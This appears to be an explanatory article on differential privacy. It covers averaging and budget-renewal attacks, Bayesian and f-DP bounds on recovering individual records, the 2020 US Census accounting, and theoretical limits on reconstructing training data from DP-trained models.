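Averaging divides the variance of the attacker's error by L, and the accounting rule determines κ. Under basic composition, κ grows as L² log L, which is faster than L, so extra copies make the attacker's estimate worse. With ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁵, the standard deviation of the error is about 14Δ for 2 copies and 70Δ for 40. Under zCDP, κ is L/(2ρ), and the error is Δ√(2/ρ) for any number of copies, the same as for the random groups. With ρ set to give the same ε and δ, this error is about 9.8Δ.

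All of these errors are far larger than the range of possible blood pressures, so the attacker learns almost nothing about Alice from these estimates. Under basic composition, the attacker does worse with repeated queries because the hospital uses a loose accounting rule and adds more noise than its budget requires, not because repetition itself protects anyone.

The attacker gets new directions by changing who is in the group or what the query measures about each patient. With random groups, least squares needs about n different queries to determine every bit. After that, queries on further groups only measure the same n bits again, which is why the error does not depend on k.

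Queries can also vary while the group stays the same. Suppose the hospital publishes the average of the patients' values, then the average of their squares, then of their cubes, and so on. Each average would be the same if patients swapped values, so the attacker can at best recover a sorted list of values without knowing whose they are. Recovering that list for a group with m different values takes at least m such averages.

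Beyond some point, releasing more powers increases the attacker's error. The simplest case is a single value, for example at half the allowed maximum. By Zhang and colleagues' formula, its first four powers carry 95% of the information in the entire infinite series, because high powers of a number below 1 are close to zero. Under zCDP, the attacker's error variance is the same with two releases as with one, but 42% higher with four, because the budget is spread over releases that carry little information. The exception is values at the very edge of the allowed range, where higher powers can keep helping the attacker.

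These are local Cramér–Rao bounds, which limit the precision of estimates that are right on average for all values close to the true one, under this particular kind of noise. Zhang and colleagues state that the bounds are neither DP guarantees nor limits on arbitrary attackers. An attacker who knows the possible range of blood pressures can use it to get an error below the bound. The analysis of varied queries also requires quantities that change smoothly, so it doesn't directly cover exact counts of categories, such as the number of diabetics.

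### Querying a released table or model

Now suppose the hospital uses ρ = 0.5 once, to publish 100,000 noisy counts. An attacker who looks up the same count 10,000 times gets the same number each time, because the hospital drew the noise once, before publication. Averaging therefore doesn't reduce the noise. Anything the attacker does with the published counts is post-processing and uses no more of the budget.

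The same holds for a synthetic table made with DP, or for a model trained with DP-SGD. A model that generates text may pick its words at random, and an attacker can average out that randomness by repeating the query. But this only gives a more accurate estimate of the model's weights, which still contain the noise from training. An attacker may need many queries to find out what a model contains, but no number of queries can get past the limits that applied when the hospital released the weights.

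A query adds to the privacy loss only if answering it uses the private records again. A chatbot that looks up patients' notes before it replies does use them, even if the underlying model has a DP guarantee. A hospital that retrains its model every month on the same patients also uses their records again. Each retraining is a new release, and its privacy loss adds to the earlier losses. If the hospital trains a model without DP and adds noise to each of its answers, every answer is a separate release from the private data, and the averaging attack works again.

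### When the total keeps growing

A fixed budget protects people only if it covers everything released about them. Renewing the budget is the most direct way to lose this protection. *Privacy Loss in Apple's Implementation of Differential Privacy on MacOS 10.12* (Tang, Korolova and colleagues, 2017) documents a case. Apple's system added noise to each piece of data, such as an emoji or a new word, on the user's own computer before sending it to the company. Each piece had an ε of 1 or 2. By studying the code and configuration files, Tang and colleagues found that the system allowed a total loss of up to 16 per day across four applications. It renewed the budget daily, and anything unused carried over. One of the applications didn't yet work on Macs, so the actual limit there was 6 per day, or 2,190 over a year.

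If the budget renews daily and somebody uses randomised response with ε = 1 to report the same secret bit every day, each report is true 73% of the time. The majority of 7 reports is right 91% of the time, and the majority of 31 reports is right 99.7% of the time. An attacker would have to know which reports came from the same person, and Apple said that it sent no user or device identifiers with them. Tang and colleagues measured how much privacy loss Apple's system permitted, but they didn't recover anyone's data.

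Renewal is still in commercial use. The cloud data company Snowflake offers DP for database queries, and its *Working with privacy budgets* explains that the system periodically resets the recorded privacy loss to zero, by default every week. The stated reason is that analysts haven't yet learned anything about newly arrived data. This holds only for new rows. The old rows are often still in the table, and analysts still have their earlier answers about them. If the hospital with 1,000 patients resets a budget of ρ = 0.5 every week and keeps the same patients, the total reaches 26 after a year. The attack with random groups then gets about 96% of the bits right, compared with 60% in the first week.

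Giving each analyst a separate budget causes a similar problem. If ten analysts each have ρ = 0.5 and pool their answers, the total is ρ = 5, and they get about 79% of the bits right. This matters for the Attribution API, a draft web standard for measuring whether people who saw an advertisement later bought something. W3C's *Attribution Level 1* (2026) limits how much information each browser contributes to the results for any one site. *Cookie Monster* (2024), the design behind the standard's accounting, uses composition to show that the limits for colluding sites add up.

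*Big Bird* (Tholoniat, Chen and colleagues, 2025) proves that separate budgets can fail even when nobody colludes. First, new data can depend on other sites' results. Whether a news page shows an advertisement for shoes or hats may depend on bids that both sellers based on earlier measurements, so the shoe seller's next measurement contains traces of what the hat seller learned. Second, if the system adds a shared limit on top of the separate ones, that limit can itself leak information. If many sites run a second query only when their first result is high, the shared limit is more likely to run out when the true value is high, so a new site can learn something from having its query refused. In both cases, the loss to a single site can exceed its own budget by an amount proportional to the number of other sites. These are worst-case constructions and don't measure how much leaks in ordinary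 use.

As a remedy, Tholoniat and colleagues propose one budget per device that covers all sites together. An attacker could then register many domains and use up the budget so that honest sites get no results. Their system therefore limits how much of the budget any one site can use and how many new sites a single click can involve. The draft standard has since adopted their system. Each budget covers only the data from one period, such as a week. A new budget therefore never applies to old data, which avoids the problem with Snowflake's reset. However, a habit that shows up in every week's data can still become clear over time.

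A privacy budget may not count all the information that leaks. On the Mac, Apple's system recorded only words that the user hadn't typed before. Tang and colleagues note that anyone with access to the computer's database could type an unusual word and see whether a new entry appeared, which would reveal whether the owner had ever used it. No amount of noise in the entries would prevent this. Snowflake warns that a data provider can't monitor the privacy loss from queries that an analyst runs in another account. And if two hospitals treat the same patient and each publishes statistics with ρ = 0.5, the patient's total privacy loss is ρ = 1, although each hospital has kept to its own budget. If one hospital publishes exact counts instead, that total is no longer finite.

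## How much the budget can raise the odds of recovering one record

Once a hospital has added up the ε for everything it releases, it can use Bayes' rule to calculate a limit on how well an attacker can guess one patient's record. The limit is simplest to state in terms of odds, the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong. Seeing the output of an ε-DP mechanism can multiply the odds on any guess by at most e^ε.

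### Deriving the limit

Suppose the attacker knows every record in the table except Alice's and has a prior, which assigns a probability to each record Alice might have. The hospital publishes an output a, and the attacker uses it to guess her record. Let G be the set of records for which this guess would count as correct, and let p be the prior probability that Alice's record is in G.

Take any record x in G and any record y outside it. The table with x in Alice's row and the table with y there differ by one replaced record, so they are adjacent. The output a is therefore at most e^ε times as likely with x as with y. Since this is true of every such pair, it is also true on average: a is at most e^ε times as likely if the guess is right as if it is wrong. Bayes' rule multiplies the prior odds by exactly this ratio, so the odds after seeing a are at most

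e^ε · p/(1 − p).

Converting the odds back into a probability gives

Pr[guess is right, given a] ≤ e^ε / (e^ε − 1 + 1/p).

At ε = 0 the right-hand side equals p. The right-hand side increases with p, so substituting the baseline, the value of p for the best possible blind guess, gives an upper limit that holds for every guess. *A Unified Framework for Adversary-Aware Differential Privacy Bounds* (Swanberg, Annamalai and colleagues, 2025) proves a more general form of the result that also covers attacks on many people at once.

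The derivation doesn't depend on how the attacker arrived at the guess, so the ceiling holds for any attack. G can also be any set, so tolerance for error affects the ceiling only through the baseline p. Suppose patients' ages are spread evenly over 80 years. An attacker who has to name Alice's exact age has a baseline of 1.25%, and at ε = 1 the ceiling is 3.3%. If being within two years is good enough, five ages count as correct, so the baseline rises to 6.25% and the ceiling to 15%.

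### What the ceiling is for different secrets

The table gives the ceiling for secrets whose possible values are all equally likely.

| Secret | Baseline | ε = 0.1 | ε = 1 | ε = 3 | ε = 10 | ε for even odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes/no bit | 50% | 52.5% | 73% | 95% | 99.995% | 0 |
| One of 100 values | 1% | 1.1% | 2.7% | 17% | 99.6% | 4.6 |
| One of 10,000 values | 0.01% | 0.011% | 0.027% | 0.2% | 69% | 9.2 |
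| Nine-digit number | 1 in 10⁹ | 1.1 in 10⁹ | 2.7 in 10⁹ | 20 in 10⁹ | 2 in 100,000 | 20.7 |

At ε = 10, the guarantee gives almost no protection to a yes/no diagnosis, but an attacker has almost no chance of recovering a random nine-digit number. The upper bound on the attacker's chance of success reaches 50% at ε = ln(1/p − 1), where p is the chance of guessing the secret without access to the model. Each extra digit in a random secret therefore raises the ε needed to reach 50% by about 2.3.

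Secrets that people choose for themselves are much easier to guess than random ones. Swanberg and colleagues calculate how small ε must be, with δ = 10⁻⁵, for a release to close no more than 5% of the gap between the baseline and certainty. For a random nine-digit number, ε can be as high as 17.8. For the most popular nine-digit password, it can be no higher than 0.25, because a few choices such as 123456789 are so common. For names in the emails of the energy company Enron, which an attacker can partly guess from the surrounding text, the limit is 2.37. The last two limits depend on how Swanberg and colleagues modelled the attacker's prior.

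If half the patients are diabetic, randomised response reaches the ceiling exactly. Swanberg and colleagues show that it also does so for secrets with more than two values, as long as no value is more than e^ε times as likely as another.

With a more lopsided prior, the attacker may guess no more accurately on average. Suppose 10% of patients are diabetic and ε = 1. A report of "diabetic" raises the chance that Alice has the disease from 10% to 23%, so the best guess is still that she doesn't. A report of "not diabetic" raises the chance that she doesn't have it from 90% to 96%, which is the ceiling for p = 0.9. The attacker therefore guesses "not diabetic" in both cases and is right 90% of the time, the same as without any report.

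### The informed attacker

*Reconstructing Training Data with Informed Adversaries* (Balle, Cherubin and Hayes, 2022) defines an informed attacker for machine learning, who has all the training data except the target record, the released model's parameters, and the training algorithm with all its settings. The attacker may also have side knowledge about the target. An attacker who knows this many of the records is hardly realistic. If the training involved no randomness, the attacker could retrain the model with each candidate record and see which version matched the released one.

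Balle and colleagues give two reasons for assuming that the attacker knows every record but one. The first is that DP compares two datasets that differ in only one record, which matches the position of such an attacker. The second is that a defence against this attacker also works against weaker ones. *Protecting Sensitive Data in Image Synthesis via PAC-Private Adaptation for Diffusion Models* (2026) explains that an informed attacker can ignore the other records and run any attack that uses only the published output. Most of the published bounds that *From Pixels to Privacy-Sensitive Features* (2026) compares assume an informed attacker.

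The formula can give too low a ceiling when records depend on each other. Suppose Alice has an identical twin in the same table, and 1% of people have a certain genetic condition. An informed attacker knows the twin's record, and so knows Alice's status before the hospital publishes anything. This attacker's baseline and ceiling are both 100%. A stranger starts at 1%, and at ε = 1 the formula gives a ceiling of 2.7%. But the twins' records change together, so the stranger's odds can increase by a factor of e² instead of e, and the true ceiling is 7%.

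So no weaker attacker can exceed the informed attacker's ceiling, but its own odds may rise by more than e^ε. Balle and colleagues note that limits on how far an uninformed attacker's beliefs can move don't generally hold unless the records are independent. Giving the attacker all the other records avoids this problem because the prior then describes only what remains unknown about Alice.

### Reconstruction robustness

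Balle and colleagues turned this kind of limit into a definition. An attack succeeds if the error between the true record and the attacker's version, under a chosen measure, is at most a threshold η. A mechanism is (η, γ)-reconstruction robust for a given prior if, whatever the other records are, no attack succeeds with probability above γ. The probability is over both the prior and the mechanism's randomness, so γ limits the attack's success rate on average, not for each particular output.

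They consider the choice of error measure and threshold a policy question, and think it should reflect the smallest leak that would significantly harm someone. For example, a reconstructed photograph that clearly shows a car's number plate may do harm even if the background is wrong.

Balle and colleagues write κ for the baseline. They prove that an ε-DP mechanism is reconstruction robust with

γ = κe^ε,

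and that a ρ-zCDP mechanism is reconstruction robust with

γ = exp(−(√ln(1/κ) − √ρ)²),

as long as ρ is below ln(1/κ).

For hard-to-guess secrets, κe^ε is almost the same as the ceiling from Bayes' rule. At ε = 10, both give about 2 in 100,000 for the nine-digit number. But for a bit that is equally likely to be 0 or 1, at ε = 1, κe^ε is 1.36, which sets no limit because a probability can't exceed 1, while Bayes' rule gives 0.73. Balle and colleagues trace an earlier bound, for records with a finite number of possible values, to research on information flow in computer systems. When all the values are equally likely, that bound equals the ceiling from Bayes' rule. Their own result doesn't require the number of possible values to be finite, and it extends to the kinds of DP that Gaussian noise satisfies.

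They also prove a converse for an attacker who is choosing between two candidate records and initially considers one e^ε times as likely as the other. If no such attacker can do better than naming the initially likelier record, for any pair of records and any remaining data, then the mechanism must be ε-DP. Protecting against reconstruction for every prior of this kind is therefore as demanding as DP itself. A mechanism with a much weaker guarantee can still stop an attacker who starts out knowing little.

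### What δ adds

With δ above zero, as Gaussian noise requires, no ceiling below certainty has to hold for every output, because the mechanism may occasionally publish Alice's whole row. What remains is a limit on average success. Let β be the ceiling that Bayes' rule gives for ε alone. For one record, Swanberg and colleagues' bound under (ε, δ)-DP comes to

β + (1 − β)δ.

This is the success rate the attacker would have if the mechanism revealed the record with probability δ and otherwise allowed the highest rate that ε permits.

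For a yes/no bit, a δ of 10⁻⁵ makes no practical difference. But for the nine-digit number at ε = 1, β is 2.7 in a billion, and δ adds about 3,700 times as much. If a secret is very hard to guess, nearly all of the ceiling can come from δ, even when δ is well below one over the number of patients.

The same ceiling, with a slightly larger ε, also applies to individual outputs, apart from some rare ones. *Bounds on the Posterior-to-Prior Ratios for Inclusion Belief under Bounded Differential Privacy* (Sørensen, Christensen and colleagues, 2026) derives this for an attacker who knows all but one of the people in a dataset and wants to know whether a particular person is the last. Suppose the mechanism is (1, 10⁻⁶)-DP and there are two equally likely candidates for the last place. If the person is in the data, the attacker's confidence that they are included stays at or below 76%, instead of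 73%, except with probability at most 10⁻⁵.

For Gaussian noise, the exceptions are outputs far out in the tails. When σ equals the sensitivity Δ, an output that shifts the odds between two candidates by more than a factor of e⁵ occurs about three times in a million. In Sørensen and colleagues' simulations, the ceiling failed several orders of magnitude less often than their theoretical limit allows. The limit is conservative because it counts an output as a possible failure if the privacy loss is too large for even one alternative candidate, although the attacker's belief depends on the average over all of them.

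### Using the whole error curve

A Gaussian mechanism satisfies DP with a different δ for every ε, so any single pair leaves out most of what is known about it. Kulynych and colleagues use the full f-DP curve instead, where f(α) is the lowest miss rate of any test with false alarm rate α. Their bound is

success ≤ 1 − f(baseline).

The same formula applies to reconstruction, attribute inference and singling out, in which the attacker tries to write a description that fits only one person in the data.

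The proof compares the real dataset with one where a stand-in has replaced Alice's record. An attacker can use any event to test which dataset the hospital used, guessing the real one if the event happens. The test's false alarm rate, α, is the probability of the event with the stand-in. The probability of the event with the real record is then at most 1 − f(α).

Suppose Alice's record is z, and let α_z be the probability that the attacker's guess counts as correct for z when the stand-in replaces her record. With the real record, that probability is at most 1 − f(α_z). The attacker's overall success rate is the average of this probability over the prior. Because the curve 1 − f is concave, meaning that its slope never increases, the average of 1 − f(α_z) is at most 1 − f(the average of α_z). The average of α_z is the success rate of guessing Alice's record from an output that doesn't depend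 on it, which can't exceed the baseline. Since 1 − f never decreases, the attacker's overall success rate is at most 1 − f(the baseline).

For Gaussian noise the bound is Φ(Φ⁻¹(baseline) + μ), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and μ = Δ/σ. Suppose the hospital releases one fair bit with σ = Δ, which means ρ = 0.5. The different methods give:

| Method | Highest possible success rate |
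|---|---|
| Bayes' rule with one pair, ε = 5.8 and δ = 10⁻⁶ | 99.7% |
| Balle and colleagues, from ρ | 98.4% |
| Kulynych and colleagues, from f | 84.1% |
| The best possible attack | 69.1% |

The best attack checks whether the output is closer to 0 or to 1. Kulynych and colleagues have a separate bound for secrets with two possible values, which gives exactly 69.1% here. Swanberg and colleagues extend their bound to f-DP by applying it to every (ε, δ) pair on the curve and taking the lowest result. The extended bound also gives 69.1%, and in their single-record comparison it was substantially tighter than 1 − f(baseline) at every privacy level.

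Under pure DP, the bound 1 − f(baseline) is again weaker than the one from Bayes' rule. For a fair bit at ε = 1, it limits the attacker's chance of success to 82% instead of 73%. It improves on the earlier bounds based on Rényi divergence and zCDP.

A tighter bound lets a data holder add less noise for the same risk. Kulynych and colleagues simulate a system that answers queries with Laplace noise at ε = 0.2 each. If the attacker's baseline is 10% and the holder will accept a rise of 20 percentage points, the standard accounting allows 5 queries and theirs allows 15. They also fine-tuned the language model GPT-2 to classify sentences by sentiment, with enough noise to keep the attacker's advantage below 15 points for any baseline. Accuracy was 52% with noise set by the Rényi method and 70% with noise set by theirs.

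### The 2020 US Census

The US Census Bureau added noise from a whole-number version of the Gaussian distribution to its 2020 tables. Kulynych and colleagues analysed the state-level data, which satisfy DP with ε = 10.6 at δ = 10⁻¹⁰, and calculated the most that the release could raise an attacker's chance of success across all baselines. For the same tables, this worst-case advantage is over 99 percentage points when calculated from ε and δ alone, 73 from Rényi divergence and 52 from the f-DP curve. If the noise behaves like a single Gaussian, an advantage of 52 points means that an attacker with a baseline of 24% could succeed up to 76% of the time.

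The advantage can be much smaller for a particular goal. Kulynych and colleagues consider an attacker who wants to know whether somebody has a disease that affects 1 person in 10,000, and find an advantage below 0.001 points. An attacker who answers "no" for everybody is already right 99.99% of the time, and the release almost never provides enough evidence to change that answer.

The result depends on what the attacker is trying to guess as well as how rare it is. Suppose the secret is instead one of 10,000 equally likely values, a baseline of 0.01%. With Gaussian noise and the same worst-case advantage of 52 points, the attacker's maximum chance of success, 1 − f(baseline), is about 1%. That is a hundredfold rise, but an advantage of only about one percentage point. Kulynych and colleagues warn that choosing too low a baseline could make a release look safer than it is.

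The ε of 10.6 also covers only one of eight geographic levels, which range from the whole country down to single blocks. *A Sieve-Accelerated Quadrature Method for Exact Privacy Accounting* (Su, Su and Wang, 2026) gives the total budget for the Demographic and Housing Characteristics File, one of the main Census products, as ρ = 4.9622, which converts to ε ≈ 26 at δ = 10⁻¹⁰ by the usual formula. With that ε, Bayes' rule puts the ceiling on the chance of recovering a random nine-digit number above 99%. But for Gaussian noise with the same ρ, the ceiling given by 1 − f(baseline) is about 0.2%.

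Even ρ slightly overstates the privacy loss. Su and colleagues computed the exact f-DP curves for the file and found that the Bureau could have reduced the variance of its noise by 15% to 25% and kept the same privacy guarantee.

### Why a real attack may fall far short

More exact privacy accounting removes some of the slack in these bounds. The rest remains because DP has to cover the worst pair of adjacent datasets, while the attacker may be choosing between records that hardly differ.

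Suppose the hospital publishes the sum of its patients' ages. Ages run from 0 to 100, so replacing one patient can change the sum by up to 100, and the hospital adds Gaussian noise with σ = 100. The attacker knows every other patient's age, and knows that Alice is between 45 and 55, with all 11 ages equally likely, so the baseline is 9.1%. With μ = 1, Kulynych and colleagues' bound on the attacker's chance of success is 37%.

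But every age the attacker is considering is within 5 years of 50, so replacing any of them with 50 would change the sum by at most 5. *Ball Differential Privacy* (2026) gives a bound for Gaussian noise that uses this smaller distance instead of the full sensitivity. With μ = 5/100, the attacker's chance of naming Alice's exact age is at most 9.9%.

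## Exact and approximate recovery of a detailed record

DP limits approximate recovery of a record as well as exact recovery. However, an approximate match is easier to guess without access to the model, so a smaller privacy budget is enough to make success likely.

Suppose Alice's test result is a whole number from 0 to 999, with every value equally likely. An attacker who has to name it exactly has a baseline of 0.1%. If being within 50 is good enough, 101 values count as correct, and the baseline is about 10%. The ceilings from Bayes' rule are:

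| Goal | Baseline | ε = 1 | ε = 2 | ε = 5 | ε for even odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact value | 0.1% | 0.3% | 0.7% | 13% | 6.9 |
| Within 5 | 1.1% | 2.9% | 7.6% | 62% | 4.5 |
| Within 50 | 10.1% | 23% | 45% | 94% | 2.2 |

At ε = 2, the attacker has almost no chance of guessing the exact result but could get its rough size right almost half the time. At ε = 5, the guarantee hardly protects the rough size, but the exact value is still fairly safe.

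How close an attacker gets to these ceilings depends on the mechanism. Suppose the hospital divides the range into ten blocks of 100 values and uses randomised response at ε = 2 to report which block contains Alice's result. The report is true 45% of the time, and the middle of the right block is within 50 of every value in it, so the attacker nearly reaches the ceiling for the tolerant goal of guessing within 50. However, the attacker names the exact value only 0.45% of the time. If the hospital instead uses randomised response over all 1,000 values, the attacker names the exact value 0.73% of the time, which is the ceiling, but guesses within 50 only 10.7% of the time, hardly better than the baseline. This is because a false report is equally likely to be any other value in the range, however far it is from the true one.

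How much error to tolerate depends on the secret. Mukherjee and Lokam (2023), in *On the Query Complexity of Training Data Reconstruction in Private Learning*, give the example of a billionaire's net worth. An estimate that is off by about a billion dollars reveals little that isn't public, while one that is off by a hundred dollars suggests somebody has been through the accounts. They ask how many times an attacker must query an ε-DP mechanism to get the expected squared error down to β². The answer, for the worst such mechanism and up to a constant factor, is

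ln(D²/β²) / ln((e^ε + 1)/2),

where D is the largest possible distance between two records. For Alice's test result, an error of half a unit requires about 2.5 times as many queries as an error of 50. Each query here is a fresh run of the mechanism on the same data, not a question to a released model.

### A minimum error for a record with many dimensions

A colour image of 64 × 64 pixels consists of 12,288 numbers. An attacker can learn what a patient looks like without recovering all of them exactly, so it makes more sense to ask how large the attacker's error must be. Balle and colleagues' reconstruction robustness limits the chance that an attacker gets within a chosen distance of the record. To use it, one has to know how often a blind guess would land that close, which is hard to work out for complicated data.

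Cairney-Leeming, Bombari and Mondelli (2026), in *A Sharp Transition in Data Reconstruction under Differential Privacy*, bound the average squared error instead. Let x be a record of d numbers and x̂ the attacker's version of it. The normalised error is the average of ‖x − x̂‖² divided by the average of ‖x‖². It is 0 for perfect recovery and 1 for an attacker who answers zero for every number. For any ρ-zCDP mechanism and any attack,

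normalised error ≥ (1/2πe) · exp(2(h − ρ)/d).

Here h is the differential entropy of the record after it is rescaled so that its numbers have an average square of 1. It measures how uncertain the attacker is about the record beforehand. The bound holds for an informed attacker if Alice's record is independent of the others.

The proof combines a limit on what the mechanism can reveal with a limit on what anybody can do with so little information:

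1. As α approaches 1, the limit on Rényi divergence that defines ρ-zCDP becomes a limit of ρ on the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the outputs for any two candidate records. This divergence is the average privacy loss.
2. The mutual information between the record and the output measures how much the output reduces the uncertainty about the record. It equals the average divergence between the output for the true record and the output averaged over all candidates. Averaging can't increase the divergence, so the mutual information is also at most ρ.
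3. The attacker computes x̂ from the output, and computation can't add information about x. The mutual information between x and x̂ is therefore at most ρ too.
4. After seeing x̂, the attacker is uncertain only about the error x − x̂. Of all errors with a given average squared length D, Gaussian errors have the most entropy, (d/2) · ln(2πeD/d). The entropy left over can't exceed this, so a small D would require the attacker to have removed more uncertainty than ρ allows.

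The last step uses rate-distortion theory, the part of information theory that determines how accurately a message of limited length can describe something. The attacker is like someone who receives a compressed image, and ρ limits the file's size in nats (one nat is about 1.44 bits).

If the record's numbers are independent Gaussian variables with mean 0 and variance 1, the entropy term cancels the constant in front, and

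normalised error ≥ exp(−2ρ/d).

For d = 12,288, this gives:

| Budget ρ | ε at δ = 10⁻⁶ | Minimum normalised error | Its square root |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8.4 | 0.9998 | 0.9999 |
| 6,144 (d/2) | about 6,700 | 0.37 | 0.61 |
| 61,440 (5d) | about 63,300 | 0.00005 | 0.007 |

The privacy budget in the first row, ρ = 1, is close to one that people use in practice. Cairney-Leeming and colleagues give ρ ≈ 1.05 as the equivalent of an image classifier with ε = 8 at δ = 10⁻⁵. At ρ = 1, an attacker who wants the whole image can do almost no better than a blind guess. In the second row, ε is in the thousands, and the typical error in each number is still at least 61% of what it was before the release.

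This bounds the error over the whole record, so it doesn't protect each fact in the record equally. At ρ = 1 the output can carry up to 1.44 bits, and the definition allows all of that to concern a single trait. If the mechanism added Gaussian noise to one yes/no trait and released only that, an attacker who started with even odds would be right 76% of the time, though the error over 12,288 pixels would hardly change.

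The bound is weaker for non-Gaussian data. At ρ = 0 the true minimum is 1 for any record with mean zero, but the formula gives 1 only for independent Gaussian numbers of equal variance, because they have the highest possible entropy. If the pixels are independent and each has reasonable entropy, h still grows in proportion to d, so accurate recovery is impossible when ρ is much smaller than d. Balle and colleagues had already shown this for Gaussian records and for records spread evenly over a ball. At d = 20, the new bound is tighter than theirs for Gaussian records, and for the ball unless ρ/d is close to zero.

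### Recovering a record from a linear model

Cairney-Leeming and colleagues also give an attack that succeeds when ρ is much larger than d, because a lower bound on error doesn't show whether any attack comes close to it.

Suppose a hospital fits a linear model that predicts each patient's length of stay from d measurements. It chooses the weights that minimise the prediction errors plus a penalty on large weights, then adds Gaussian noise to the weights and publishes them, a method called output perturbation. To limit any one patient's influence, the hospital caps the effect of each prediction error at C.

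Before noise is added, the pulls on the fitted weights sum to zero. Each patient's record pulls the weights in its own direction, with a strength equal to the patient's capped prediction error, and the penalty pulls the weights towards zero. The attacker knows every record except Alice's, and so can add up every pull except hers. That total is the opposite of Alice's pull, which is her record multiplied by a single unknown number. Without noise, the attacker would therefore learn all d of her measurements exactly, up to that one number.

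With noise, the attacker does the same calculation on the published weights and gets a multiple of Alice's record plus an error. The variance of the noise on each weight is

2R²C² / (λ²ρn²),

where R is the greatest length a record can have, n is the number of patients and λ is the strength of the penalty. The attacker's calculation multiplies the noise by a factor of order n, which cancels the n² in this formula. If each measurement has an average square of about 1, then R² is about d, so the noise in each recovered measurement has a variance of order C²d/ρ. Alice's own measurements come through multiplied by a number of order C. The squared error relative to the squared record is therefore of order

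d/ρ,

which is small when ρ is much larger than d.

The attack works only if the number of patients is at least of order d, the penalty is neither too weak nor hidden by other effects, and C is not large compared with the random variation in patients' stays. It also fails if the model predicts Alice's stay almost perfectly, because her record then has little effect on the model. The attacker must still work out the record's sign and scale. For an image, that means choosing between the picture and its negative and guessing the overall contrast.

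Together, the two results put the transition at ρ ≈ d. The word "sharp" in the paper's title refers to how this threshold grows with d; the error doesn't drop suddenly at ρ = d. The lower bound falls exponentially as ρ increases, while the upper bound on the attack's error falls only as d/ρ, multiplied by an unspecified constant. At ρ = 5d, the lower bound for a Gaussian record is 0.00005, and the upper bound is 0.2 times that constant.

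### When the data have fewer dimensions than they seem to

The 12,288 numbers in a real image are far from independent, because neighbouring pixels are usually similar and faces have eyes in roughly the same places. Suppose every image in a dataset is a combination of the same s patterns. Then s numbers are enough to describe each image, and the images lie in an s-dimensional subspace. Cairney-Leeming and colleagues prove that in this case the threshold moves from ρ ≈ d to ρ ≈ s.

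The lower bound changes because the attacker is uncertain about only s numbers, so the same ρ nats go further. The attack improves because the attacker, who knows the patterns, can discard any part of the noisy estimate that isn't a combination of them. The noise is spread over all d directions and the record lies in only s of them, so this removes most of the noise and none of the record. The error falls from order d/ρ to order s/ρ. (If the images keep the same overall length, the penalty λ has to be stronger by a factor of about d/s for this to work.)

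With s = 100 and ρ = 100, for example, the Gaussian formula gives a minimum error of 0.14. Somebody who used d = 12,288 in place of s would get 0.98 and conclude that the image was safe.

The experiments follow the predicted scaling. On synthetic records spread evenly over a sphere, with 1,000 training examples and d from 10 to 10,000, a boundary near ρ/d = 1 separates successful attacks from unsuccessful ones. When the error is plotted against ρ/d, the curves for different values of d fall on top of each other. The same happens for photographs of elephants and pandas from ImageNet, a large public image collection, at resolutions from 12 to 12,288 numbers per image.

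For the lower threshold, the synthetic records had 1,000 dimensions but lay very close to a subspace of s dimensions, with s between 10 and 1,000. The attacker had to estimate the subspace from the known records, and the curves for different s lined up when plotted against ρ/s. The pictures of frogs and trucks from CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images, don't lie in any such subspace, so the attacker kept only the s patterns that account for most of the variation between images. The curves again lined up, except that with s = 10 the error eventually stopped falling as the budget grew, because ten patterns can't fully reproduce a picture. An attacker can therefore recover a coarse version of a record with a much smaller budget than a detailed version would need.

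These are small tests of a simple model. Each point is an average over three attacked records for the synthetic data and six for the images. The stated ρ covers the training but not the choice of settings, which also used the data. The attack depends on the balance of forces in a linear model and on knowing every other record. If two records are unknown to the attacker, the calculation gives only the sum of their pulls, which generally can't be separated using the model. The lower bound, however, holds for any ρ-zCDP mechanism, including the training of deep networks, though it doesn't show how far ρ has to rise before attacks on those networks succeed.

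### Attackers with no prior knowledge

An older approach treats Alice's record as an unknown quantity that the attacker estimates from the output, much as a statistician estimates a parameter from a sample. Guo, Karrer and colleagues (2022), in *Bounding Training Data Reconstruction in Private (Deep) Learning*, derive two bounds this way. The first uses Rényi DP of order 2, which limits the Rényi divergence of that one order to ε. For a single number with a range of M, an unbiased attacker, whose estimates are right on average for any true value, has an average squared error of at least

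M² / (4(e^ε − 1)).

If ages run from 0 to 100, the typical error in an attacker's estimate at ε = 2 is at least about 20 years. Guo and colleagues point out that this is useful protection, even though an attacker could do well at membership inference at the same ε.

The formula only bounds the error of unbiased attackers, and a sensible attacker isn't unbiased. At ε = 0.5, it gives a typical error of at least 62 years, but an attacker who ignores the output and always answers 50 is never wrong by more than 50 years.

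The first bound also weakens very quickly as the budget grows, and extra dimensions don't help. For an image with 12,288 independent pixels, each uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, and ρ = 10 (which corresponds to ε = 20 in this bound), the minimum typical error per pixel is about 0.00002. The mutual-information bound gives 0.24 for the same image and budget, compared with 0.29 for a blind guess, and also covers biased attackers.

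The second bound uses Fisher information, which measures how much the distribution of the output shifts when the record changes slightly. It can be computed separately for each record. In a test with 12,665 handwritten zeros and ones, the first bound gave a minimum average squared error per pixel of 0.02, while the second gave a minimum above 1 for every image. Guo and colleagues treat 1 as perfect privacy. But *From Pixels to Privacy-Sensitive Features* (2026) points out that an attacker who guesses the midpoint of the range for every pixel has an error of at most 0.25, so the second bound can't hold for all attackers.

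When Guo and colleagues attacked a model with very little noise, they recovered some images more accurately than the bound allowed. They suggest that the attack was strongly biased on images that were hard to reconstruct. The Fisher information was still a good guide to which images were at risk, and the attack recovered those with the highest values perfectly. In a separate test on CIFAR-10, the images with the highest values would be hard even for people to classify, while those with the lowest were typical examples of their class.

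*Bounding Reconstruction Attack Success of Adversaries Without Data Priors* (Ziller, Riess and colleagues, 2024) analyses an attack by someone who knows only the data's dimension. The attacker can choose the model that the victim trains with DP-SGD, which may be possible when several hospitals train a model together. They pick a model with a single linear layer and make its output the quantity that training minimises. The gradient for each image is then the image itself, so the attacker receives the image clipped to length C, with noise of standard deviation σC on each pixel.

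For an image of N pixels, the expected correlation between the true image and what the attacker sees is at most 1/√(1 + Nσ²). If the attacker gets T noisy copies and averages them, σ² drops to σ²/T. Ziller and colleagues compare this with the best chance of a much better-informed attacker, who has ten candidate images, knows that one of them is the right one, and only has to pick it out. With N = 1,000 and σ = 1:

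| Copies | Total ρ | Picking the image out of ten, at most | Correlation with the image, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 38.9% | 3.2% |
| 10 | 5 | 97.0% | 10.0% |
| 100,000 | 50,000 | 100% | 99.5% |
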